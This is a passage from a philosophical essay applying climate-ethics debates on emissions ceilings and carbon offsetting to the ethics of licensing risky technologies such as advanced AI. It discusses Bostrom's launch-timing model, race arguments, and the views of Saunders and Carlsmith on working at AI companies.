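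It is hard to check what the companies have traded. The budget of 1 in 10,000 over ten years gave each of 200 AI releases a share of 1 in 2 million. If one company cancels a release and sells its share to another, the buyer may release a model with a risk of 1 in a million. But if the buyer's estimate is a hundred times too low, this one release uses up the whole decade's budget. It would still be harmless 9,999 times in 10,000, so probably nobody would notice the mistake. A power station that under-reported its emissions by a factor of a hundred would have fuel bills that contradicted its report. The regulator could also make it hand in the missing allowances later, whereas an AI company cannot undo a risk it has already taken with everyone's lives.

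Dangerous technologies can also change one another's risks. A model that designs proteins may be fairly safe until another company releases one that can run a laboratory, which makes the first model more dangerous although its own company has done nothing new. These are good reasons not to let companies trade risks, at least until outsiders can estimate those risks far better. They also make a shared ceiling harder to administer, but they do not weaken the case for one.

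### Time to correct a mistake

Most climate damage builds up over decades. If an emissions ceiling proves too high, governments will see more heatwaves and failed harvests, and they can lower it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to change the rules, so a regulator cannot permit a technology that could cause it and plan to tighten the rules after the first disaster. This makes the duty stronger for such technologies.

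Climate damage is harder to correct than this suggests. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit now will keep warming the planet for more than 1,000 years, so lower emissions next year will not undo this year's. Lukas Tank argues that justice therefore requires people to bring their lifetime emissions, not just their current ones, down to net zero. The climate also has tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of it keeps changing by itself. As Greenland's ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. A government that waits for visible damage may act too late to save the ice sheet. That is a reason to set stricter ceilings on emissions, but climate damage still differs somewhat from extinction, because ice sheets take centuries to melt and people can move away from the coast.

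An emitter cannot take credit for corrections that other people might make. Cullity does not reduce his estimate for the possibility that later generations will remove the gas from the air, because people can complain about a threat even if they may manage to avert it. This seems too strict when applied to defences that already exist, since any estimate of how many people a virus would kill has to allow for hospitals. But it is a fair answer to a developer who counts on other people to invent a defence after the release.

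### Two ways to offset

Emitters can also pay to offset their emissions. Stefánsson reports that offsetting the 1,200 tonnes an average American emits in a lifetime costs as little as $6,000, or about 20 cents a day. Broome thinks people who successfully offset all their emissions do no harm by emitting, and therefore no injustice. If he is right, perhaps a technology company could satisfy its duty in the same way.

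The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity distinguish two ways of offsetting emissions. Sequestering takes greenhouse gas out of the atmosphere, for example by planting trees. Forestalling prevents someone else from emitting, for example by supplying a village with cleaner stoves. They think sequestering can make emissions permissible as far as risk is concerned, but that forestalling generally cannot.

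Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* sets out the cases behind this view. A man's motor boat releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, causing one expected cancer death in the town downstream. If he also runs an extractor that removes 100 units, the town is as safe as if he had stayed at home. But if the townspeople have already paid him to remove 100 units, he cannot count that work against his boating, because he already owed it to them. In a third case, he extracts nothing and pays his neighbour Ned to cancel an equally dirty trip. The town is again no worse off than if he had done nothing, but Barry and Cullity still think he acts wrongly. They compare the outcome with one in which neither man goes boating, and by that standard he has added one expected death.

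Even the extractor doesn't put every molecule back where it would have been, so different people may fall ill. Barry and Cullity use a lottery in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* to explain why this does not count as imposing a risk. Suppose 100 people each have a numbered ball in a bag, and the person whose ball is drawn will be harmed. If you shake the bag just before the draw, there is a 99% chance that somebody different will be harmed. But each person's chance of harm is 1 in 100 both before and after you shake it, so you have made nobody's prospects worse. Barry and Cullity argue that the same is true of someone who emits a tonne and removes a tonne at the right time. She may change who dies in a flood decades from now, but on the evidence available when she acts, she makes nobody more likely to die.

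### Whose risk goes down

Stefánsson objects that we owe duties of justice to particular people. Someone who breaks Abel's window must fix that window, and can't make up for it by fixing Beatrice's bicycle. The weather is so sensitive to small changes that emissions in one place and new trees in another will cause some storms and prevent others, with different victims. Someone who offsets her emissions may therefore harm one person and protect another, which doesn't fulfill her duty to the person she harms. Stefánsson concludes that she has more reason to give the money to a charity that does more good. By his figures, $6,000 would save one or two lives from malaria, while spending it on offsets would save at most seven years of life.

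Barry and Cullity reply that he has confused two claims. When someone emits and offsets, some people will probably suffer harm that they would otherwise have escaped. It does not follow that she has increased anyone's chance of harm. A man who polluted one river and cleaned another would increase some people's chance of harm, because he would endanger one town to protect a different one. They add that pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing changes the timing of many drivers' journeys, and so probably changes who will have an accident later.

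Barry and Cullity have the stronger argument about the threshold duty, because that duty concerns people's chances given the available evidence. Stefánsson may still be right about the malaria charity, but that is a question about how to do the most good. Maheshwari, in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022), disagrees with him about the charity too, arguing that an offset can fulfil some of an emitter's duties to specific people and that this gives the emitter a stronger reason to buy it.

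Barry and Cullity's defence is weaker when the offset comes late. They accept Broome's lower estimate that a lifetime's emissions shorten other people's lives by six months in total, spread over more than 1,000 years of warming. If offsets lag behind emissions by a year on average, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or about four hours of life. They compare this with 50 years of driving, which they expect to take 80 hours of life from young pedestrians alone. But Mintz-Woo (2024) points out in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms* that trees take decades to absorb their carbon. With an average delay of 30 years, the same arithmetic gives about 130 hours, which is more than their figure for driving. Mintz-Woo also cites research showing that many forest projects do not deliver the extra savings they promise.

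Elson (2024) defends offsets in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* and sees nothing morally special about staying at home, compared with flying and offsetting the flight. Mintz-Woo replies that not intervening is the default when an act might hurt somebody, just as not buying a lottery ticket is the obvious default when people are unsure whether to buy one. This seems right for new technologies too. The people at risk can reasonably compare their prospects with what they would be if the company did not release its product.

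### Whether an offset can buy permission

Berkey agrees that it is wrong to pay Ned off if no extractor exists, because the boater is then using Ned's bad intentions to excuse his own trip. But he thinks Barry and Cullity's rule goes wrong when both methods are available. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, extraction costs $1 a unit, and Ned will cancel his trip for $50. If the man goes boating, he has three ways to offset the trip:

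| Offset | Cost | Toxin left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Extract 100 units | $100 | 1,100 units |
| Pay Ned to stay at home | $50 | 1,100 units |
| Pay Ned and extract 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units |

The townspeople should prefer the last option, but Barry and Cullity's rule forbids it and permits the first. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least what full extraction would cost, in whatever way reduces the danger most. This would make luxury emissions much more expensive to offset. Offsets are cheap partly because most people who ought to buy them do not, and Berkey thinks nobody should profit from other people's failure to do their duty.

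Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, objects even to boating with an extractor. Three buttons illustrate the objection. Button A gives you as much pleasure as a martini. Button B gives you the same pleasure but adds one expected cancer death in a neighbouring community. Button C removes one expected cancer death there and can be pressed with either A or B. Pressing B and C leaves the community as safe as before, but it is still wrong, because you could have pressed A and C. The objection is strongest when C is free and weaker when C is expensive, since people do not have to pay for every rescue they can afford.

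A more general objection comes from John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*. Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. Nobody thinks the donation makes the arson permissible. John and colleagues argue that if helping other people can make even one wrong act permissible, we must give up at least one of four plausible claims:

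- Some acts are too seriously wrong for any offset to make them permissible.
- If an offset can make one wrong act permissible, some offset can do the same for an act that is only negligibly worse.
- If one act is at least as seriously wrong as another, and that act is at least as seriously wrong as a third, then the first is at least as seriously wrong as the third.
- Between any two acts that differ noticeably in how wrong they are, there is a possible act that falls in between.

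The argument starts with a minor wrong that an offset makes permissible. The last two claims let us build a chain of acts from there to arson or murder, each only negligibly worse than the one before. By the second claim, if an offset works for one act in the chain, some offset works for the next. Some offset would therefore make even arson or murder permissible, which contradicts the first claim. John and colleagues conclude that helping other people never makes a wrong act permissible, and that carbon offsetting, as people practise it now, fails for this reason.

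A defender of the threshold duty might reject the second claim, since he already accepts that societies must draw some lines in slightly arbitrary places. That justifies a legal cut-off, but John and colleagues are asking which acts are wrong before anyone passes a law. Barry and Cullity have a better reply. They argue that someone who sequesters their emissions has made nobody's prospects worse, and so has imposed no risk and has no wrong to make up for.

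John and colleagues test this reply with the case of a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws them her bulletproof vest, not knowing who will put it on. The vest lowers each civilian's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, but she has plainly acted wrongly. Barry and Cullity could answer that she set out to kill people, and that they never claimed an act is permissible just because it adds no risk. Hill rules out this answer with the case of a man who fires into a crowd because he is curious about his gun, which can also dissolve other people's bullets in mid-air.

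*Increasing the risk that someone will die* (Byrne 2022) offers a way to distinguish these shooters from someone who flies and offsets. A gunman is about to play Russian roulette on Ben, with four bullets in an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps it for a six-chamber revolver, which raises Ben's chance of death from 4 in 8 to 4 in 6. She then steals a bullet, which brings it back to one half. Byrne thinks Annie has not wronged Ben even if he dies. She affected the risk that Ben would die, but there was never any risk that *she* would kill him. Byrne thinks carbon emissions are like this, whereas the mercenary and the man with the curious gun risk killing people themselves.

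This is the most promising distinction between flying and arson, but it is not clear how it applies to technology companies. A company resembles Annie if a terrorist uses its model to make a virus, but looks more like the mercenary if the model itself kills people.

### Offsetting a risk of extinction

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone in the next ten years. The company that wants to release it offers to build vaccine factories, which will reduce the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 1 in 10,000 over the same period. Stefánsson's objection does not apply here, because extinction would kill the same people whatever caused it. The company would be endangering and protecting the same eight billion people. In that respect, its offset would be better than planting trees to offset emissions.

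Hill's objection still applies, because the company could build the factories without releasing the system, and everyone would be safer. Releasing the system and building the factories is like pressing B and C. The case would be different if the system were needed to prevent the pandemic, because Steigleder allows some risks that are necessary to prevent greater ones. But the company would then be defending the release by what the system does, and it would not need an offset.

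A company can offset the risk it adds only if there is enough other risk for it to remove. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in a million, so eliminating this danger entirely would offset only one ten-thousandth of a 1% risk. Engineered pandemics may be a much larger danger, but nobody knows how large, or how much a given factory would reduce it, whereas researchers can at least check a forest project by counting the trees. If the company claimed to offset all of its added risk but overstated the benefit of its factories tenfold, nine-tenths of that risk would remain.

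The company might instead pay a rival to cancel an equally dangerous release and then go ahead with its own. Barry and Cullity's rule forbids this kind of forestalling. Berkey's rule would also forbid it if no machine can extract a risk of extinction as it would a toxin, because he thinks nobody may go boating when the toxin can't be extracted. Allowing such payments would also reward anyone who threatened to release something dangerous.

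The closest equivalent to sequestering carbon is removing the danger that one's own product creates. A laboratory can destroy its stocks of a virus, and a developer can try to remove a model's knowledge of how to make nerve gas. But these are ordinary safeguards, and an accurate estimate of the risk already takes them into account. They also have to come before the release. Once a virus is spreading, or people all over the world have copied a model, nobody can remove an equivalent quantity, as they could with carbon dioxide. However far a company reduces the risk of its own release, the remaining risk must be within the limit.

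### Limits without blame and shared ceilings

Emissions law is still a good precedent for limiting what people do without blaming them. Mintz-Woo prefers compulsory measures, such as carbon taxes and emissions trading, to voluntary offsets, because most people are not morally motivated to deal with climate change and those who are motivated find it hard to know what would work. A compulsory limit on dangerous technology likewise does not depend on the consciences of company leaders.

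The precedent also holds where the danger is cumulative. Suppose each laboratory that alters influenza viruses has a 1 in 10 million chance a year of starting a pandemic, and governments will tolerate a total risk of 1 in a million a year. Ten laboratories would reach that limit, and an eleventh would exceed it, however careful it was.

Governments would then have to choose which ten laboratories may operate, and Shue's work on emissions suggests a fairer method than selling every place to the highest bidder. He proposed giving poor people a basic emissions allowance that nobody could buy from them and letting the market allocate the rest. Governments could similarly reserve places for research on diseases that are already killing people before offering any to laboratories with less urgent projects. This method does not suit a technology that could cause a catastrophe in a single release.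 The licensing of nuclear plants and medicines is a closer model for that kind of technology.

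## Lost benefits and rival developers

Requiring a license for a dangerous technology can also cause harm. If the technology would have cured diseases, people will die while regulators examine it. And when regulators turn down a careful developer, a careless one elsewhere may go ahead. Both harms seem greatest for advanced AI, and they lead to the two most serious objections to acting on the threshold duty.

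### What delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent a large share of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He concludes that going without it is not safe either, and compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to playing Russian roulette. He considers only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work.

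His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

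> (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), p₀ the initial risk and r the rate at which research reduces it. The best time to wait is

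> t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years. The risk at launch is still about 19%. Another year of research would reduce it by about two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the people who would die during that year.

Further versions add other things people care about. These are the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research reduces the risk by 10% a year:

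| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, better life and some aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

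The answers can change completely with the assumptions. If research does not reduce a 50% risk, someone who values all years equally should launch at once, while someone who discounts future years at 3% should never launch unless life afterwards would be better.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours developing it quickly and then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

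The paper is right that delay harms people, and supporters of a pause should say so. But its numbers depend on people having no other way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer launch. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the answer more than most of the factors he models.

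An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. A man with 5 years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 80%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only at a risk below 22%. Bostrom recognises this conflict and notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. That is a good reason to take their interests seriously, but it doesn't show that they may risk the child's life.

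Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people may do to one another. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, yet hardly anyone would think this justified the killing. A defender of the model can reply that killing people at random is different from launching a technology that may fail, and that it leaves people with much more unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they appeal to considerations other than life expectancy.

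The comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A surgeon may operate because her patient consents. Even if an operation would raise the average life expectancy of a whole ward, she may not perform it on patients who refuse.

### Whether the case for delay is utilitarian

Many supporters of delay rely mainly on the argument that, because so many people could live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs the benefits of getting a technology sooner.

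Some advocates of faster development reply that the case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might build their own. If those systems were conscious and lived well, their future might contain as much welfare as a human one. A strict utilitarian does not care which species has the good lives, so she would have little reason to regret the replacement itself. She would still regret the deaths of people now alive, but those people also lose most from delay. These advocates conclude that supporters of delay must either show that AI lives would contain less of value, which they rarely try to do, or admit that they value the human species for its own sake.

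This is a fair challenge to utilitarians, though it is hard to settle because there is little evidence about what such a civilisation would be like. It does not affect the threshold duty, which does not depend on utilitarianism. A man who murders a family and moves into their house wrongs them, even if he enjoys living there more than they did. People killed by an AI system would have the same complaint against whoever launched it, however well its successors lived.

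### Doing harm and allowing it

A defender of the duty might say that a company that holds back a cure does not harm anyone. Most people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. If they hear of one person in danger elsewhere, they may drive on and leave him to die. But if he is trapped on the road ahead, they may not drive over him to reach the five. Either way, one person dies and five survive, but the rescuers kill him only if they run him over.

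James Rachels challenged the distinction by comparing a man who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance with a man who plans to do so, finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems as bad as the first. This shows that allowing a death can be as wicked as causing one, particularly when saving the victim would be easy, but it does not show that the difference never matters. Foot's rescuers have no wicked motive, and it still matters whether they leave a man to die or kill him by driving over him. Keating's view that avoiding harm takes priority over providing benefits depends on a similar idea.

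On this view, a company that decides not to build superintelligence breaks no negative duty to people who later die of cancer, because the disease kills them, not the company. They may have a claim to be helped, but not in ways that put everyone else in grave danger.

Opponents of a ban have a good answer to this. A state that prohibits a technology stops others from helping, rather than merely declining to help. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, we would not say that the gunman merely failed to provide a benefit. A government that forcibly stops companies from speeding up medical research seems to be in the same position as the gunman.

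But whether blocking a rescue is wrong depends on whether the rescuer was entitled to carry it out. Suppose a police officer stops Foot's rescuers just before they run over the trapped man, and the five people drown. She has used force to prevent a rescue, but she has not wronged the five, because they had no right to be saved that way. A state that bans a technology because it exceeds the limit on risk is like the officer, while a state that bans a safe medicine is like the gunman, and the patients who die have a serious complaint against it.

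Whether a ban is justified depends on how dangerous the technology is, not on the state's use of force to enforce it. But because the state uses force, it has a duty to have evidence for the ban and to prohibit no more than it needs to. A system that could kill everyone may be too dangerous to launch, but that is no reason to stop a narrower program that only predicts which molecules will bind to a tumour.

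The man on the road in Foot's case gains nothing from the rescue, whereas superintelligence might save many of the people it endangers.

### Normative inevitability

Steigleder's test for practices that both endanger and protect people is whether the serious risk they impose is "normatively inevitable", meaning that it is part of preventing greater risks that people cannot prevent more safely. Electricity and industrial farming cause some deaths, but they also protect people from cold and hunger. Criminal courts will sometimes convict an innocent person, but everyone's rights would be less secure without them. The test also requires that everyone exposed be better protected overall and that society support the victims.

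People need not all bear equal risks. Steigleder adapts John Rawls's argument that inequalities of wealth and power can be just when they benefit the worst off. If spreading a risk more evenly would make even the most exposed people less safe, they have no reason to want the change. But their basic rights must be secure, and they or at least their descendants must be able to leave the exposed group. Those who gain most should also pay most towards supporting the victims.

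So the people who bear the risk must be among those who gain protection. Suppose floods give each of a city's 100,000 residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of death every year, and a dam would reduce that to 1 in 100,000. The dam would also give each of 500 villagers, who live above the flood line in the next valley, a 1 in 5,000 chance every year of dying in a collapse. Expected deaths would fall from 100 a year to 1.1, but the dam fails the test because it would make the villagers less safe.

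It would be terrible to let 99 people die every year for that reason. But Steigleder also thinks more important rights can take priority over less important ones, so the city could make the villagers sell their homes at a good price and move before it builds the dam. To save lives, the city would infringe their property rights, as Thomson's rescuers do when they break open the box of medicine, but it would not make anyone risk death for somebody else's safety.

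Bostrom's argument is strongest as a claim of normative inevitability. Ageing will kill nearly everyone, and if only superintelligence can prevent that, perhaps its risks are acceptable for the same reason as those of electricity. Whether they are acceptable depends on the person. Suppose launching superintelligence carries a 1% risk of extinction but otherwise halves everyone's yearly chance of death. For a 75-year-old with a 3% yearly chance of dying, the launch would lower the chance of dying within ten years from 26% to about 15%. For a healthy 20-year-old, it would raise that chance from 0.7% to about 1.3%.

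The 20-year-old will also grow old, so the launch may improve her chances over her whole life. But she can get most of the same benefit if developers wait ten years and make the system safer, so launching today is not the only way to prevent the greater risk to her. It is hard to tell the 75-year-old to wait, because he may not be able to. But endangering her would have to be justified by her own consent or protection, not by his need.

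Superintelligence would meet the test more easily if safety researchers had clearly run out of ideas, if medicine had no other way to slow ageing, and if the evidence for the benefits were as good as the evidence about the risks, but none of these is true yet. A vaccine against a common and deadly disease can meet the test today, because it protects nearly everyone who takes it and doctors can exempt the few people it would endanger.

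A company would have to show that people need this particular launch, at this time and with these precautions. Companies may be tempted to defend the broader practice instead. Medical research as a whole certainly protects people, but that does not justify every experiment. Steigleder similarly argues that a modern economy needs financial markets but not every risk that traders take with other people's livelihoods.

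### "If we don't, someone else will"

Developers can accept this argument and still say that somebody less careful will build the technology if they stop. They may mean that stopping would change nothing, or that their taking part makes everyone safer. A company cannot consistently claim both, because if it is so easy to replace that its absence would make no difference, its presence cannot make much difference either.

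The claim that stopping changes nothing is an old excuse. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because somebody else would do it otherwise. Derek Parfit later imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither person's shot made a difference to whether he died, but Parfit held that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. Likewise, a hired killer is still a murderer even if the gang had a substitute ready.

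The claim is probably also false for a leading AI company. Such a company attracts investors and researchers, and discovers methods that others copy. If it stopped because the work was too dangerous, politicians and its rivals' employees might take the danger more seriously.

The claim that taking part reduces the danger is much more serious. Suppose there is a 30% chance of disaster if a rival leads the development of superintelligence and a 15% chance if we do. It seems that we could halve the danger by joining the race, but this depends on what happens after we join:

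| Situation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| We stay out and the rival leads | 30% |
| We join and lead, and the rival never launches | 15% |
| We join with an even chance of leading | 22.5% |
| We join with an even chance, but the added competition raises both risks by 10 points | 32.5% |
| We join and lead, and the rival launches later anyway | 40.5% |

The last figure assumes that the two launches are independent, so humanity survives both with a probability of 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%. We get the full benefit only if we are sure to win and our victory also stops the rival or makes its system safe. If staying out let us campaign for a treaty with a 30% chance of stopping everyone, the total risk would be 0.7 × 30%, or 21%, which is slightly lower than the risk with an even chance of leading.

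The estimates are also suspect. The rival may believe that its system carries a 15% risk and that ours carries 30%. Each company would then join the race because it thought its own system was safer, and at least one of them would be wrong.

### Jim, George and the strict duty

But suppose that joining would reduce the risk from 30% to 15%. Someone who thinks a duty binds her whatever others do would still refuse, because 15% is 1,500 times a limit of 1 in 10,000, and she would hold others responsible for the wrongs they commit. Most of us would respond similarly to a man who justified endangering our children by saying that his competitor would endanger them more.

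Bernard Williams's best-known example, from 1973, tests this view. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians. As a guest's privilege, their captain offers to let Jim shoot one of them himself. If he does, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, all twenty will die. Utilitarians think it is obvious that he should shoot. Williams suspected they were right that Jim should shoot, but he did not think it was obvious, because each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves.

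Few people think the Indians have a complaint against Jim if he accepts, when they are begging him to. If he picks his victim at random, each one's chance of death falls from certainty to 1 in 20. A duty owed to particular people should allow for this, since it exists for their sake rather than Jim's. For the same reason, the threshold duty should make an exception for a company that really could halve everyone's risk when nobody could reduce it further. This would be a case of normative inevitability, in which the rival is the greater danger.

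Williams's other example is closer to a technology company's situation. George, a chemist who needs work, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to somebody who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams doubted that taking the job could be right. Nobody's life is under immediate threat, and George would spend years doing work he objects to for a benefit he may never see. He could also come to believe in the work.

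An AI company is usually in George's position, with the added difficulty that it expects to make a great deal of money. The people it endangers have not begged it to go ahead, and it relies on its own estimate of its rival. These are reasons to keep the exception narrow. Otherwise every developer could use it, just as every boater could excuse his own trip by paying Ned to cancel one. A firm rule against racing may save more lives than case-by-case judgement, since people in a race judge their own conduct badly. Opponents of such a rule answer that the rule against murder works because nearly everyone accepts it, while a company that withdraws alone may accomplish little. That is a good reason to seek a rule that covers everyone, but it does not entitle a company to assume in the meantime that it is the exception.

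### A rule for racing

William Saunders worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years before he resigned. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because you think the world will be better off if you win. Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Under this principle, the evidence about benefits must be as rigorous as the evidence about risks, and independent reviewers must check it. The benefits must also exceed the harms by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, in case the calculations are wrong.

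He also ranks the kinds of evidence for safety. A mathematical proof would be best, though he thinks it impossible for AI. The next best kinds are a solid theory of the technology, a safety case that scientists broadly accept, and thorough tests that fail to find dangerous abilities. If a system has behaved dangerously and its developers have patched that one behaviour without understanding it, the patch ranks near the bottom. A general feeling that the system is probably fine ranks last.

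Joining the race at 15% to prevent a risk of 30% falls far short of this rule, because it prevents only twice the danger it creates. One commenter on *Principles for the AGI Race* called the tenfold margin "crippling", since a responsible developer who followed it might never do anything that could cause great harm. Another thought it mattered more whether a large, varied group of people with no financial interest had examined the decision and agreed with it. In reply, Saunders withdrew the tenfold margin for extinction risks and suggested something like 95% confidence that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias.

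This is a better standard, because the reliability of the estimate matters more than the size of the apparent benefit. But a company would need to be 95% sure that it will win, that its rival will then stop, and that its own presence is not speeding up the race. If it were 95% sure of each, and the three were independent, it would be only 86% sure of them all. Saunders's rule is also weaker than the threshold duty in that it compares total benefits with total risks, so it could allow a company to endanger one group for the sake of another.

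### Joining a company one would not license

Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He doubts that the medical and economic benefits justify the danger, and thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years. The only viable justification he sees for building superintelligence now is that somebody else will do so otherwise.

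Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thinks working there may be his best chance of helping the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because it can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger, set an example to the industry and support regulation. He feels worse about the future when he imagines the industry without it. He is less sure of Anthropic's net benefit than he would like to be, but he does not think his decision depends on it, since a person can do good work inside an organisation that does harm overall. He also accepts that good consequences may not make such work permissible. He has a fairly strong intuition that it is permissible for some of the safety researchers he knows, but he does not try to prove it.

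Carlsmith considers whether a company should act as it wants all companies to act. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Carlsmith objects to this as an argument for stopping first, because some developers have said things that suggest they would go ahead even if everyone else agreed to stop. One company's restraint would therefore not be part of a shared policy.

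One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* thought the essay read like a full justification for *not* taking the job, and that Carlsmith should have worked for an international treaty instead. Another, on the LessWrong copy, asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in a company whose product he might have to judge unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value, but acknowledged that some risk of bias remained.

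The criticism about shares is the stronger one. A person can consistently want a law against an activity and work to make it less dangerous until that law exists. A safety researcher who reduces the risk of a launch does not impose that risk in the way the executives who order it do. But this defence holds only while the employee's work makes the system safer and does not mainly help the company sell it. An employee who would lose a fortune by concluding that his work fails this test is badly placed to judge whether it does.

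Carlsmith's defence works less well for his employer than for him, because an individual can say that the launch will happen with or without him, while the company decides whether it happens. The company can argue that its rivals would go ahead anyway, but then it should support rules that would stop every developer, including itself. Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic should be ready to support such rules, and that a time may come when it should leave the race even if its rivals do not. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

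The excuse that someone else will go ahead is even weaker for a government that can refuse both companies, because it can point only to other countries. Saunders fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but he fears even more a race in which both sides neglect safety. He would require any country that races to check how close its rival really is, write down in advance when it would stop, and try negotiating, which demands little compared with racing. Some scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the atomic bomb first. When it became clear that he would not, Joseph Rotblat resigned, but the project went on.

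## Which limits the duty supports

Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but only a government could have stopped it. If making a technology breaches the threshold duty, its makers ought to stop, but we need a further argument to show that anyone may force them to.

### From a wrong to a power to stop it

Some rights do not justify state intervention. If a woman promises a man that she will turn a pirouette and then breaks her promise, she violates his right, but the state should not force her to dance. The state has a stronger reason to protect rights to life and health, because so much depends on them and people can rarely defend them alone. The neighbours of a chemical works, for example, cannot inspect it or shut it down. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill defined a right as "something which society ought to defend me in the possession of", which fits these rights well even if it does not fit all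 rights. On the kind of theory Steigleder defends, people also have positive rights to assistance, so a government that ignores a dangerous plant may itself wrong the people who live beside it.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights said that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. The case concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in April 1993, which buried the slum houses below and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life because its officials knew about the danger and did too little.

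Even when people have a right to protection, a regulator should choose the least restrictive measure that brings the risk below the limit. If new valves would make a plant safe enough, the regulator should not close it. It should also publish its rules in advance, apply them equally to every operator, and let operators appeal to somebody independent.

Enforcement can also endanger people, and the state owes them the same duty as a company does. Suppose a foreign laboratory's AI project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and bombing the laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war that would kill 2 billion people. The expected death toll is 8 million from the project and 20 million from the bombing. The bombing would therefore expose the average person to a 1 in 400 chance of death, compared with 1 in 1,000 from the project. The project is still wrong, but the government has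 to find another way to stop it.

### Paying afterwards

Liability leaves companies the most freedom, because they may take any risk as long as they pay for the harm. Under strict liability, victims need not prove fault. But liability works only when companies can pay. In 1957 American insurers would cover a nuclear power station for no more than $60 million, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Utilities would not build reactors with so little insurance against such large claims. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8% of the study's highest estimate of property damage.

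The cap has since risen to roughly $16 billion. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceeded that, every reactor operator in the country would contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion.

The Supreme Court upheld the liability cap in 1978, partly because a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for suing a utility that might soon run out of money. That is sensible as a point about compensation, but it also shows why liability cannot replace a limit on risk, since the operator would not bear most of the cost of a catastrophe even without a cap.

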